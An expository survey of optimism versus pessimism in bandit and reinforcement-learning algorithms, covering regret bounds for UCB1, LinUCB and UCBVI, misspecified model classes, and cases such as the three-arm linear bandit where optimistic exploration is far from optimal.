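# Optimism and pessimism in reinforcement learning when the model may be wrong

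## What do optimism and pessimism mean for a learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. At first, the agent has to choose among actions without knowing what they are worth. Optimism and pessimism are two rules for making that choice. An optimistic agent rates each action by the highest value consistent with its data, and a pessimistic agent uses the lowest. Theorists mostly recommend optimism for agents that can keep experimenting and pessimism for agents that must learn from existing records. Nearly all the mathematics behind both recommendations assumes that the agent's model of the world has the right general form.

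### Bandits and Markov decision processes

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, a repeated choice among a set of actions. It is named after a gambler's choice among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently, so the actions are called arms. In each round the agent picks one arm and sees a noisy reward from that arm alone. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the example of a news website that picks a headline for each visitor and observes whether the visitor clicks. The site never finds out whether the same visitor would have clicked on a different headline. A doctor choosing a treatment has the same problem, and medical trials were the field's original motivation. Companies now routinely run bandit algorithms. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) lists Uber, Adyen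 and Expedia among the users of one recent method.

In a Markov decision process (MDP), unlike in a bandit, an action can affect the agent's later options. The agent observes a state, such as a patient's vital signs, takes an action and receives a reward. It then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. The agent has to learn a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state. A bandit is an MDP with one state (Jiang and Xie, 2025, *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*), so a method that fails on some bandits cannot be safe on MDPs in general.

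### Regret, and whether the agent can collect more data

Researchers usually score a bandit agent by its regret. Regret after T rounds is T × μ* minus the sum of the mean rewards of the arms the agent chose, where μ* is the mean reward of the best arm. Because the formula uses means, luck on single draws does not count. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero and the agent is learning. An agent whose regret grows in proportion to T keeps losing at the same rate.

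An agent that always chooses the arm with the best average reward so far can settle permanently on a worse arm. Foster and Rakhlin describe two arms, one that always gives a reward of 1/2 and one that gives 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing. The agent tries each arm once and then follows the averages. With probability 1/4, the better arm gives nothing on its only trial. The agent then never tries it again, and its expected reward is 1/4 lower per round than if it chose the better arm.

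Regret suits online learning, in which the agent chooses the actions whose results it learns from. In offline (or batch) learning, the agent must choose a policy using only a fixed dataset. Jiang and Xie attribute the interest in offline methods to the risk of experimenting on people. Terrible early decisions are acceptable when an algorithm learns by playing a simulated game but not when it learns by treating patients, and accurate simulators of patients are hard to build. The usual score in offline learning is simple regret, which is the mean reward of the best action minus that of the single action the agent finally chooses.

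### One formula for three attitudes

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, put optimism, pessimism and the greedy rule of following the averages into a single family. Suppose the data contain n_i rewards from arm i. The agent chooses the arm with the largest value of

sample mean of arm i + α/√n_i

where α is one number, the same for every arm. A positive α gives a bonus to arms with little data, which is optimism. A negative α penalises them, which is pessimism. Setting α to zero gives the greedy rule.

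The square root is there because the average of n noisy rewards typically misses the true mean by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves the error. For k arms with noise no more spread out than a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and a tolerated failure probability δ, let β = √(2 log(k/δ)). By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's true mean lies below its upper confidence bound (UCB), which is its sample mean plus β/√n_i. Separately, the same guarantee holds for the true means lying above the lower confidence bounds (LCB), which subtract β/√n_i instead. The optimist with α = β picks the arm with the highest UCB, and the pessimist with α = −β picks the arm with the highest LCB.

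Three arms are enough to make the rules disagree. The last three columns of the table give each arm's score under each rule.

| Arm | Pulls | Sample mean | 1/√n | Optimist (α = 1) | Greedy (α = 0) | Pessimist (α = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.60 | **0.55** |
| B | 25 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.85 | **0.65** | 0.45 |
| C | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **1.00** | 0.50 | 0.00 |

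The optimist picks C, the arm with the lowest average, because four pulls leave its true mean very uncertain. The greedy rule picks B. The pessimist picks A, whose average is lower than B's but rests on sixteen times as much data. Any α above 0.5 selects C, any α below −1/3 selects A, and any value in between selects B. With δ = 0.05, the formula for β gives about 2.9, so agents using proper 95% bounds would make the same choices as the optimist and pessimist in the table.

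Whether the optimist or the pessimist chose better depends on C's true mean and on whether the agent can collect more data. Suppose C's true mean is only 0.30. An online optimist who tries C twice more and gets about 0.30 each time sees its score drop to 0.84, just below B's 0.85, and switches after losing only two rounds. An offline optimist can't correct the choice and is left with C. Now suppose C's true mean is 0.90. The online optimist discovers this by trying C, while an online pessimist keeps pulling A and never collects the data that would lead it to switch. Jiang and Xie describe optimism as leading the agent away from the situations its data cover, and pessimism as keeping it among them. The formal results about the α family give pessimism less of an advantage on fixed datasets than this example might suggest.

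### Model classes

The rule above treats each arm separately. An agent that learns this way needs some data on every arm, so its regret grows with the number of arms. This makes the approach impractical for a shop with thousands of possible prices or a site with millions of advertisements. An agent can avoid this problem by assuming that the arms are related. Slivkins lists the common assumptions, including that similar arms have similar mean rewards and that an arm's mean reward is a linear function of its known features. The linear bandit makes the second assumption. Each arm is described by d known numbers, and the agent has d unknown weights to learn, even if there are infinitely many arms.

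The agent's model class is the set of hypotheses that such an assumption leaves open. For a linear bandit, the class contains one hypothesis for every possible setting of the weights. For an MDP, it may contain hypotheses about how actions change the state, or about the long-run value of each action. Realizability is the assumption that the class contains the truth, and misspecification is the failure of that assumption. Each model in the class has a largest error over all the arms, and the misspecification level ε is the smallest of these largest errors, which is zero under realizability.

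An agent with a model class applies its optimism or pessimism to whole models. It keeps the set of models that fit the data well enough. The optimist acts on the model in that set that predicts the most reward. The pessimist scores each action by the lowest reward that any model in the set predicts for it, then takes the action with the highest score. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) argues for the optimistic version on the grounds that the agent either earns a large reward because the model is right or soon learns that the model is wrong and discards it.

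### Two arms and a wrong model

That argument can fail in a bandit with only two arms. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, study an agent that knows one feature of each arm, 3 for arm 1 and 1 for arm 2, and assumes that the mean reward is θ times the feature. Suppose the true means are 2 for arm 1 and 3 for arm 2. No θ fits both, because arm 1 requires θ = 2/3 and arm 2 requires θ = 3. The larger of the two errors is smallest at θ = 1.25, which predicts means of 3.75 and 1.25. Each prediction is off by 1.75, so ε = 1.75.

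The agent estimates θ by least squares. Leaving noise aside, after n₁ pulls of arm 1 and n₂ pulls of arm 2 the estimate is

(6n₁ + 3n₂) / (9n₁ + n₂)

which is a weighted average of 2/3 and 3 whatever the mixture of data. The estimate is therefore always positive. For any positive θ the model predicts three times as much from arm 1 as from arm 2, so the greedy rule always picks arm 1 and loses 1 per round.

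Suppose the agent begins with ten pulls of arm 2. The estimate is 3, the model predicts a reward of 9 from arm 1, and the agent switches. Arm 1 gives a reward of 2. The estimate falls to 0.90 after ten pulls of arm 1 and to 0.69 after a hundred. By then the model predicts 2.08 for arm 1, which is nearly right, and 0.69 for arm 2, whose average reward was 3. The ten early observations are still in the dataset, but the hundred from arm 1 outweigh them because arm 1 has a larger feature.

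Optimism and pessimism do not help. If the noise has standard deviation 1, the standard error of the estimate at this point is about 0.03, and an interval of two standard errors either side runs from roughly 0.63 to 0.76. The optimist acts on 0.76 and the pessimist on 0.63, and since both numbers are positive, both agents choose arm 1. A pessimist would choose arm 2 only if it had so little data that its interval reached below zero, because three times a negative number is worse than the number itself. That choice would be right by accident, and as data accumulate the interval shrinks and that agent also settles on arm 1.

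Here, acting on the wrong model does not reveal its error, contrary to the textbook argument. The model with θ = 2/3 correctly predicts a reward of 2 from arm 1 and is wrong only about arm 2, which the agent has stopped trying. An agent without the linear assumption would do better on the same 110 observations. With α = 1, the arm-by-arm rule scores arm 2 at 3.32 and arm 1 at 2.10, and the greedy (α = 0) and pessimistic (α = −1) versions also rank arm 2 higher.

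The size of ε does not determine how much harm the wrong model does. In Banerjee and Gopalan's example, the features are still 3 and 1, but the true means are 20 and 3. This raises ε to 2.75, yet the agent picks the right arm every time because the model ranks the arms correctly.

### Doubt within the class and doubt about it

A confidence bound measures uncertainty about which model in the class is true. The interval from 0.63 to 0.76 contains the values of θ that remain plausible if some value of θ is true, but the calculation does not account for the possibility that none is. More pulls of arm 1 narrow the interval without moving it closer to 3. A larger α only delays the outcome, because the width still shrinks to zero.

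Decision theorists treat ambiguity and misspecification as separate worries. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) describes people who work with a set of models and fear that none of them is correct. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) distinguishes this fear from ambiguity, in which a decision maker trusts that the set contains the right model but doesn't know which one it is. A person can worry about one and not the other, so the theory represents them separately. The α rule has only one parameter, and when the agent computes its bounds inside a model class, α describes only its attitude to ambiguity.

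Measures of uncertainty in machine learning have the same gap. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) separates errors that vanish with unlimited data and perfect training from the bias of a wrong hypothesis class, which remains until someone corrects the assumptions. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that popular methods, which measure how much predictions disagree across several trained models or posterior samples, leave out this bias. The bias tends to be included in the estimate of random noise instead. In the two-arm example, the ten rewards near 3 would look like unusually lucky draws from an arm worth 0.69.

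A model class that is too narrow can be replaced with one large enough to contain the truth. In the two-arm example, a separate parameter for each arm removes the problem, and Jiménez and colleagues accept that the error from a too-narrow class can vanish for flexible models such as neural networks. But a larger class needs more data, and training a flexible network on limited data requires techniques that favour simpler answers, which introduce their own bias. Guarantees also do not carry over automatically. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, warns that applying results for linear models to arbitrary features from a deep network violates realizability and can produce misleading confidence.

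Two toy examples leave most of the practical questions open. Someone choosing a rule for a real agent needs to know why optimism is usually better when the agent can explore and pessimism when it has only a fixed dataset, and in which problems that advice is poor even though the model class is right. If the class is wrong, they also need to know how much reward the agent can lose when ε is small, whether pessimism gives any protection, and whether the agent can detect the error before its losses grow large. Thompson sampling, which acts on one model drawn at random from the posterior, might do better or worse than either rule. Another question is what the agent should do when some mistakes are irreversible. The theory is more developed for some of these questions than for others, and Steier describes offline learning with a wrong model class as "poorly understood".

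## Why does optimism work when an agent can explore?

An optimistic agent chooses a poor arm only when it overrates that arm, and each pull reduces how much it can overrate it. An agent that can keep experimenting therefore can't keep making the same serious mistake. The regret guarantees for bandits, linear bandits and MDPs all use this argument. They also need the agent's confidence bounds to contain the true values, which in the larger problems requires a correct model class.

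### Origins of the rule

The idea goes back to *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (Lai and Robbins, 1985), which proved that regret must grow at least in proportion to log T for any rule that does reasonably well on every problem. To be confident that an arm is inferior, the agent needs to pull it about (log T)/D times, where D measures how easily its rewards can be distinguished from the best arm's. Lai and Robbins's rule achieves this rate. The agent picks a leader, the arm with the highest estimated mean among those with plenty of data, and considers the other arms in turn as challengers. It samples a challenger only if the challenger's upper confidence bound is at least as high as the leader's estimated mean.

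Lai and Robbins's bounds were hard to compute. In 1995 Agrawal introduced rules that score each arm with a simple function of its total reward. Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, credits Agrawal with the version that became standard. It is the α rule with α = √(2 ln t), where t is the current round, so arm i's bonus is √(2 ln t / n_i). Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, named this rule UCB1 and proved a guarantee that holds after any number of rounds, where earlier results held only in the limit. For rewards between 0 and 1, the expected regret is at most

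Σ 8 ln T / Δ_i + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δ_i

where the sums run over the inferior arms and Δ_i, the gap, is the difference between the best arm's mean and arm i's. With two arms worth 0.5 and 0.9, the bound is about 140 after a thousand rounds and 278 after a million.

### The core of the proof

Call w_i = β/√n_i the width of arm i's bound, and suppose that every arm's true mean stays within w_i of its sample mean throughout. If the optimist picks arm i, then

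μ* ≤ UCB of the best arm ≤ UCB of arm i ≤ μ_i + 2w_i

The first inequality holds because the best arm's mean lies below its upper bound, and the second because the agent picked the arm with the highest upper bound. The third holds because arm i's sample mean exceeds its true mean by at most w_i, and the upper bound adds another w_i. So the regret of the round, μ* − μ_i, is at most 2w_i. It can be large only when w_i is large, and in that case pulling the arm shrinks w_i quickly.

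To bound the total regret, add up the widths. The bounds now have to hold for every arm after every possible number of pulls, so β must be a little larger than for a fixed dataset. For noise with standard deviation 1, β = √(2 log(2kT/δ)) is enough for all of them to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. After its first pull, an arm that the agent pulls N times contributes at most

2β (1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√N) ≤ 4β√N

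The pull counts N of the k arms add up to T, and the sum of their square roots is at most √(kT), which it reaches when every arm gets T/k pulls. Total regret is therefore at most 4β√(kT), plus the regret from trying each arm once. With δ = 1/T, this bound is of order √(kT log T), which grows more slowly than T.

The same inequality gives the logarithmic bound. The agent can choose an arm with gap Δ only while 2w_i is at least Δ, which stops being true after 4β²/Δ² pulls. Each pull adds Δ to the regret, so the arm contributes about 4β²/Δ in total. This bound is better when the gaps are large, while the √(kT log T) bound holds however small they are.

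This proof needs realizability only to ensure that the bounds hold. For separate arms, that requires only that each arm's mean stay fixed over time and that the noise not be too extreme. Auer and colleagues point out that the arms' rewards may even depend on each other.

### Why a pessimist gets stuck

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an agent can choose between a familiar arm worth 0.5 and another worth 0.9. It has pulled the familiar arm a hundred times and has never tried the other. With UCB1's widths, the familiar arm's lower bound is about 0.20, while the untried arm's is 0, the lowest possible reward. A pessimist picks the familiar arm. The new data raise that arm's lower bound towards 0.5 and the other stays at 0, so the pessimist keeps picking the familiar arm and loses 0.4 in every round, or 400 over a thousand rounds.

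Both of the pessimist's lower bounds are correct in this example, so better statistics would not help. The chain of inequalities for a pessimist who picks arm i is

μ* − 2w* ≤ LCB of the best arm ≤ LCB of arm i ≤ μ_i

where w* is the width of the best arm's bound. The pessimist's regret is at most twice the width of the best arm's bound, whereas the optimist's is at most twice the width of the chosen arm's. Pulling arm i does nothing to shrink w*. An online pessimist can therefore lose the same amount forever, although its inequality is useful when a dataset already covers the best arm well.

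An agent can also escape this trap by following the averages and occasionally choosing an arm at random. If the rate of random choices is constant, regret grows in proportion to T, but Auer and colleagues proved a logarithmic bound on regret for a rate that falls as 1/t. Setting that rate requires a lower bound on the gap between the best arm and the next best, which the agent usually doesn't have. In their experiments, this method almost always did best when they tuned it well, but its performance deteriorated rapidly when they did not. The case for optimism in a simple bandit is that UCB1 needs no such tuning. Random exploration has a more serious problem in MDPs.

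### Linear bandits

In a linear bandit, the regret bound can depend on the number of features, d, instead of the number of arms. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, set out the method that researchers now call OFUL or LinUCB. Write x for an arm's feature vector and θ* for the true weights, so that the arm's mean reward is x·θ*. From the arms x_s it has pulled and the rewards y_s it has seen, the agent computes

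V = λI + Σ x_s x_sᵀ and θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σ x_s y_s

Here θ̂ is the least-squares estimate of the weights, with a small constant λ > 0 for stability, and V records how much data the agent has in each direction of feature space. The confidence set consists of every θ with

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ V (θ − θ̂) ≤ ρ²

This is an ellipsoid around θ̂, narrow in directions with plenty of data and long in the others. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proved that it contains θ* in every round with probability at least 1 − δ if the radius ρ is of order √(d log T). The highest reward that any θ in the ellipsoid predicts for arm x is

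x·θ̂ + ρ u(x), where u(x) = √(xᵀV⁻¹x)

and the agent picks the arm with the largest total. The term ρ u(x) is the exploration bonus. If every arm has a feature of its own, u(x) is roughly 1/√n and the rule reduces to the one for separate arms.

When arms share features, data on one arm also reduce the bonus of others. Suppose λ = 1 and the agent has pulled the arm (1, 0) 99 times and the arm (0, 1) three times. Then u is 0.10 for the first arm and 0.50 for the second. For the arm (0.6, 0.8), which the agent has never pulled, u is down to 0.40.

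The regret proof uses the same chain of inequalities to show that the loss in a round is at most 2ρ u(x) for the chosen arm x, but the widths add up differently. Each pull of x multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + u(x)², which reduces the ellipsoid's volume for a given radius. For features of bounded length, the determinant can't grow faster than about (λ + T/d)^d. Its logarithm is therefore at most of order d log T, and so is the sum of the squared widths. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the widths is at most of order √(dT log T). Multiplying by ρ gives regret of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, with no dependence on the number of arms.

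Realizability is behind every link of the chain here:

- The ellipsoid can contain θ* only if some θ* gives the mean reward of the arms the agent has pulled.
- The best arm's upper bound exceeds its true mean only if the same θ* also describes the best arm, which the agent may never have tried.
- The chosen arm's true mean is within 2ρ u(x) of its upper bound only if θ* describes that arm too.

The determinant argument doesn't need realizability, because V depends only on the features of the chosen arms, not on rewards. An agent with a wrong linear model therefore narrows its ellipsoid just as fast as an agent with a correct one. In Banerjee and Gopalan's two-arm example, the first inequality in the chain fails because the better arm is worth 3 but the model's upper bound for it is about 0.76.

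The d√T rate describes the worst case. *The End of Optimism?* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2016) proves that, even with a correct model, optimism does far worse than the best possible rule on some problems.

### Passing optimism backwards through an MDP

In an MDP, an agent may have to take several familiar steps to reach something unfamiliar. Suppose an episode has two steps. Turning left gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode. Turning right gives no reward and leads to a room with an action the agent has never tried, which could give any reward up to 1. The agent already knows what turning right does, so a bonus that applies only when choosing an unfamiliar action would never lead it to turn right. It has to include the highest possible reward in the room in the value of turning right, which raises that value to 1, above the 0.5 for turning left.

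Random exploration works badly on such problems. If the room lies behind twenty choices between two actions, an agent that chooses at random reaches it about once in a million episodes. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) gives this kind of exponential delay as a reason to prefer optimism. Its algorithm, UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), carries the bonuses back to earlier states using the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state.

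Let H be the number of steps in an episode. Before each episode, UCBVI starts at the last step and works back to the first, computing for each state s and action a

Q_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V_{h+1}(s′) + b(s, a)

where h is the step, r is the reward, P̂ is the fraction of past visits that led to each next state s′, and V_{h+1}(s′) is the largest of the Q-values at s′ one step later. The algorithm caps every value at H, the most an episode can pay when each reward is at most 1. The bonus b shrinks as 1/√n with the number of visits to that state and action. The agent then takes the action with the highest Q-value at each step. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the whole procedure as ordinary planning with estimated transition probabilities and a bonus added to the rewards.

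The proof that these values are optimistic also works backwards from the last step. After that step no reward remains, so the estimate is exact. If the values at step h + 1 are at least as high as the true optimal ones, the remaining source of underestimation at step h is the difference between P̂ and the true transition probabilities. The resulting error is of order H/√n, because it comes from averaging n draws of a number between 0 and H. The bonus is large enough to cover this error, so the values at step h are optimistic too.

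From there the argument follows the bandit proof. Up to random fluctuations and smaller terms, the regret of an episode is at most a constant times the sum of the bonuses along the agent's path. With S states and A actions, there are SA widths to shrink instead of k. Azar and colleagues obtain regret of order H√(SAT) over T steps, ignoring logarithms. A tighter bonus uses the estimated variance of the next state's value instead of its maximum range. The variances along an episode add up to no more than the variance of the total reward, which lowers the regret to order √(HSAT) and matches the known lower bound. The improved bound holds only once T exceeds about H³S³A, which is ten billion steps for 100 states, 10 actions and ten-step episodes.

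UCRL2, an older algorithm published by Jaksch, Ortner and Auer in 2010, is optimistic about the transition probabilities themselves. It keeps a confidence set of possible MDPs and acts on the most favourable one. It also covers tasks that do not divide into episodes. But Azar and colleagues give its regret as order HS√(AT), which is a factor of √S worse than the simpler UCBVI. For each state and action, UCRL2 has to bound the error in a list of S transition probabilities, while UCBVI has to bound the error in only one number, the value of taking that action.

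A newer algorithm, MVP, achieves the optimal rate for every T but needs larger constants, and the size of the bonus can matter more in practice than the proven rate. *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) compares MVP with UCBVI on RiverSwim, a standard test in which the agent must swim against a current to reach the best reward. By the end of the run, UCBVI's average loss had begun to fall but MVP's had not. Tightening the constants in UCBVI's bonus roughly halved its regret.

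For separate states and actions, realizability means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the state description leaves out something relevant, such as a patient's earlier treatments, realizability fails and the bonus no longer covers the error in P̂.

When there are too many states to count visits, LSVI-UCB replaces the counts with least squares on d features of each state and action, and uses the same kind of bonus as LinUCB. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Zheng and Xue, 2026) gives its regret over K episodes as order √(d³H⁴K), regardless of the number of states. A refinement called LSVI-UCB++ achieves d√(H³K), which is nearly the best possible. The agent still acts on optimistic values, and the algorithm computes pessimistic values only to gauge the error in them.

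LSVI-UCB needs a stronger form of realizability than a linear bandit does. At each step it fits a linear function of the features to its own optimistic values for the next state, which change as the agent learns. Its proof therefore assumes a linear MDP, in which the transition probabilities are linear in the features, so the expected next value is also linear whatever value estimates the algorithm uses. Assuming only that the true optimal values are linear would not guarantee this, and an error at one step would carry back to all earlier steps.

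### Easy problems and unlucky runs

Worst-case rates do not show how much the agent loses when the best action is clearly better than the rest, or how often it loses far more than expected. Work from 2025 and 2026 examines both more closely.

Zhang and colleagues studied linear MDPs in which every suboptimal action is worse than the best one by at least Δ. They proved that the expected regret of LSVI-UCB++ is at most of order d²H³/Δ + d⁶H⁵, ignoring logarithms. The earlier bound for LSVI-UCB was d³H⁵/Δ. Because of the d⁶H⁵ term, the new bound is guaranteed to be smaller than all earlier bounds only when Δ is below about 1/d⁴, which is 0.0001 for ten features.

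They also proved that d²H³/Δ is unavoidable for a broad class of algorithms that explore with ellipsoid bonuses, including LSVI-UCB and LSVI-UCB++. Their lower bound for any algorithm is dH³ log K/Δ. A different exploration method might therefore improve on these optimistic algorithms by a factor of up to d, but no method can avoid the H³.

Low expected regret can also hide rare runs with very high regret. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues showed that, with probability 1 − δ, the regret of a version of UCB stops growing. This is consistent with Lai and Robbins's lower bound because regret may grow in proportion to T in the remaining fraction δ of runs. In such a run, unlucky early rewards can push the best arm's upper bound below its true mean, and the algorithm then neglects that arm, much as a pessimistic algorithm would.

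*Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Khodadadian and Moharrami, 2025) bounds the probability that a version of UCBVI exceeds any given level of regret. This version replaces the logarithm inside the usual bonus with a term that grows as K^a, where a is between 0 and 1. A larger a makes the agent explore more. Its expected regret is at most of order H³SA(S + K^a)/Δ, where Δ is again the smallest gap, and the probability of extremely large regret falls roughly as exp(−K^a). For 10,000 episodes, log K is about 9 and K^0.5 is 100, so making very bad runs rarer can greatly reduce the reward in ordinary runs.

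## When is optimism a poor way to explore even with a correct model?

Optimism explores badly when the lowest-regret way to find the best arm is to pull one that is clearly not the best. An optimistic algorithm pulls an arm only if that arm might be the best, without accounting for what the pull would reveal about the others. Lattimore and Szepesvári proved that this can make optimism arbitrarily worse than the best possible rule in a linear bandit with only three arms and two features. Thompson sampling has the same fault.

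Researchers already knew of such failures in partial monitoring, a harder problem in which the agent may not see the reward of the action it takes. Suppose a factory can find out whether a part is sound only by cutting it open. Cutting a part is always worse than either selling it or scrapping it, so an optimistic agent would never do it and never learn how many parts are sound. In a linear bandit, the agent sees a reward after every pull, and the problem is barely more complicated than a bandit with separate arms.

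### The least an agent must pay

Lattimore and Szepesvári consider agents whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem in the class. This excludes an agent that always pulls arm 1, which does well only when arm 1 is best. An agent that meets the condition has to rule out every setting of the weights under which some arm other than the truly best one would be better. Otherwise it would behave the same way under the true weights and the alternative, and have high regret under one of them.

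The proof also shows that, for large T, the standard error of the estimated gap between an inferior arm x and the best arm can be at most Δ_x/√(2 log T), where Δ_x is the true gap. Over a million rounds, each gap must therefore be at least about 5.3 standard errors. A normally distributed error that large has a probability of roughly 1/T, which is small enough to offset a mistake that could lose the agent reward in all T rounds.

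The cheapest way to reach this precision is the solution to an optimisation problem. Suppose the agent pulls each arm x about m_x log T times. It should choose the numbers m_x to

minimise Σ m_x Δ_x

subject to xᵀH⁻¹x ≤ Δ_x²/2 for every inferior arm x, where H = Σ m_x x xᵀ

The sum is the regret divided by log T, and pulls of the best arm add nothing to it. H measures the data in each direction of feature space, as V does in LinUCB, and the constraint sets the required precision. If C is the smallest possible sum, no agent of this kind can keep its regret below C log T in the long run. When every arm has a feature of its own, C is the sum of 2/Δ_x over the inferior arms, which is Lai and Robbins's bound for normal rewards. When arms share features, pulls of one arm can satisfy another arm's constraint, and the plan with the least regret may rely on pulling a very bad arm.

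### The three-arm example

Suppose an optimist uses a confidence ellipsoid with squared radius α log T, where α is now a constant. The arms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1 − s, 8αs) for some small s, and the true weights are (1, 0), so the mean rewards are 1, 0 and 1 − s. *Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling* (Kirschner, Lattimore and colleagues, 2020) traces this type of example to a 2014 paper by Soare and colleagues.

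Any good agent pulls arm 1 most of the time, so it soon learns that the first weight is 1 and remains uncertain only about the second weight, θ₂. Arm 3 is worth 1 − s + 8αsθ₂, so it beats arm 1 only if θ₂ is above 1/(8α). The agent has to establish that θ₂, whose true value is 0, is below this threshold.

Arm 2 measures θ₂ directly. By the precision rule, 128α² log T pulls are enough, and each adds 1 to the regret. Arm 3's rewards contain very little information about θ₂ because the arm's coefficient on θ₂ is only 8αs. An agent relying on arm 3 would need (2/s²) log T pulls, each adding s to the regret, for a total of (2/s) log T. The table uses s = 0.0001 and α = 2, which is close to the narrowest width that Lattimore and Szepesvári's analysis supports for large T. The threshold for θ₂ is then 1/16.

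| Arm | Mean reward | Regret per pull | Information about θ₂ per pull | Regret if the agent explores with this arm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | not possible |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 512 log T |
| (0.9999, 0.0016) | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.00000256 | 20,000 log T |

The optimist stops pulling arm 2 far too early. After n pulls of arm 2, its estimate of θ₂ exceeds the true value of 0 by at most √(α log T/n), and its upper bound exceeds that estimate by at most the same amount. The upper bound is therefore at most 1 after 4α log T pulls. Arm 1's upper bound is always at least 1, so the optimist then stops pulling arm 2. With α = 2, this happens after 8 log T pulls, which provide 1/64 of the information the agent needs. The agent has to get the rest from arm 3, which adds about 19,700 log T of regret and brings the total to about 38 times the optimum.

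Reducing s makes the ratio arbitrarily large, because the optimist's regret grows as 1/s while the optimal regret stays at 128α² log T. With a larger α, the optimist would pull arm 2 for longer, but the third arm's features depend on α, so there is a bad example for every fixed α.

Thompson sampling stops pulling arm 2 for a similar reason. In the standard version for linear bandits, the agent draws weights from a normal distribution around its estimate, with covariance α times the inverse of the data matrix. After 4α log T pulls of arm 2, the standard deviation of the draw for θ₂ is about 1/(2√(log T)). The agent pulls arm 2 again only if the draw exceeds about 1, which is 2√(log T) standard deviations above the true value. This has probability below 1/T² in each round, so it almost certainly never happens.

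### How far the result goes

Both methods remain nearly optimal in the worst case over linear bandits. LinUCB's regret guarantee of order d√T still holds, including on this example. Lattimore and Szepesvári object that the worst-case measure doesn't show how much regret an agent could avoid on easier problems.

The result also describes the limit as T grows, and it may take a very large number of rounds to apply. In the example, an agent that follows the optimal plan loses about 512 log T, or 7,070 over a million rounds. The optimist loses at most about 210 over the same period, even if it pulls arm 3 in nearly every round, because each of those pulls loses only 0.0001. By the same formulas, the optimist can't fall behind until about 90 million rounds. After a trillion rounds, it has lost about 544,000, compared with 14,100 for the optimal plan.

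Jun and Zhang (2020) use this point to defend optimism in *Crush Optimism with Pessimism*. They consider an oracle that knows the truth and follows the optimal plan. For any number of rounds T, there is a linear bandit on which the oracle's regret is proportional to T, because it spends nearly every round on the informative but low-reward arm. An optimist's worst-case regret grows only as √T. They also cite an experiment by Hao and colleagues in which an asymptotically optimal algorithm trailed an optimistic one for about the first 2,000 rounds.

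However, optimism can also fail early when the model class has more structure than a general linear bandit. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) describes a problem with K arms, where arm θ gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. An extra action gives a reward of 1/(2θ), which reveals the winning arm. Because this reward is never more than 1/2, neither an optimistic agent nor Thompson sampling ever chooses the extra action. With 1,000 arms, they try about 500 losing arms on average before they find the winner. An agent that takes the extra action first has a total regret of less than 1.

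### Agents that plan for information

Information-directed sampling (IDS), Russo and Van Roy's alternative, puts a price on information. In each round, the agent chooses the probabilities of its actions to minimise

(expected regret)² / (expected information about which action is best)

The denominator is the expected fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs about which action is best. In the example with 1,000 arms, the ratio is about 126 for an ordinary arm and 0.14 for the revealing action. The agent may need to randomise, but never among more than two actions. Because the measure includes only information about the best action, the agent doesn't give up reward to learn facts that could not change its choice.

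The original version of IDS needs a prior, but Kirschner and colleagues developed a version for linear bandits that doesn't. They proved that its regret is at most of order d√T log T and that it attains the C log T optimum in the limit. In their simulations, it performed about as well as LinUCB on random problems with six arms and much better in the long run on the three-arm example. The limiting guarantee may take a long time to apply, because the lower-order terms in the bound can grow exponentially as the gaps shrink. *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) reports later simulations of the three-arm example in which its methods also beat LinUCB and Thompson sampling, and one of them was comparable to IDS. *Sparse Optimistic Information Directed Sampling* (2025) extends this work to problems in which only a few features matter.

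Another approach is to solve the lower-bound problem with estimated weights and follow the answer. Combes, Magureanu and Proutiere (2017), in *Minimal Exploration in Structured Stochastic Bandits*, extended this idea from linear bandits to any known structure. Their algorithm, OSSB, calculates a quota of pulls for each arm:

- If every arm has met its quota, the agent pulls the arm with the highest average reward.
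- If some arm has very few pulls, the agent pulls that one, to keep its estimates sound.
- Otherwise it pulls the arm that is furthest below its quota.

In simulations with 81 arms and three features, OSSB had lower average regret than Thompson sampling, Lattimore and Szepesvári's algorithm, and an optimistic method. But Kirschner and colleagues call the early algorithms of this kind impractical and criticise their worst-case regret.

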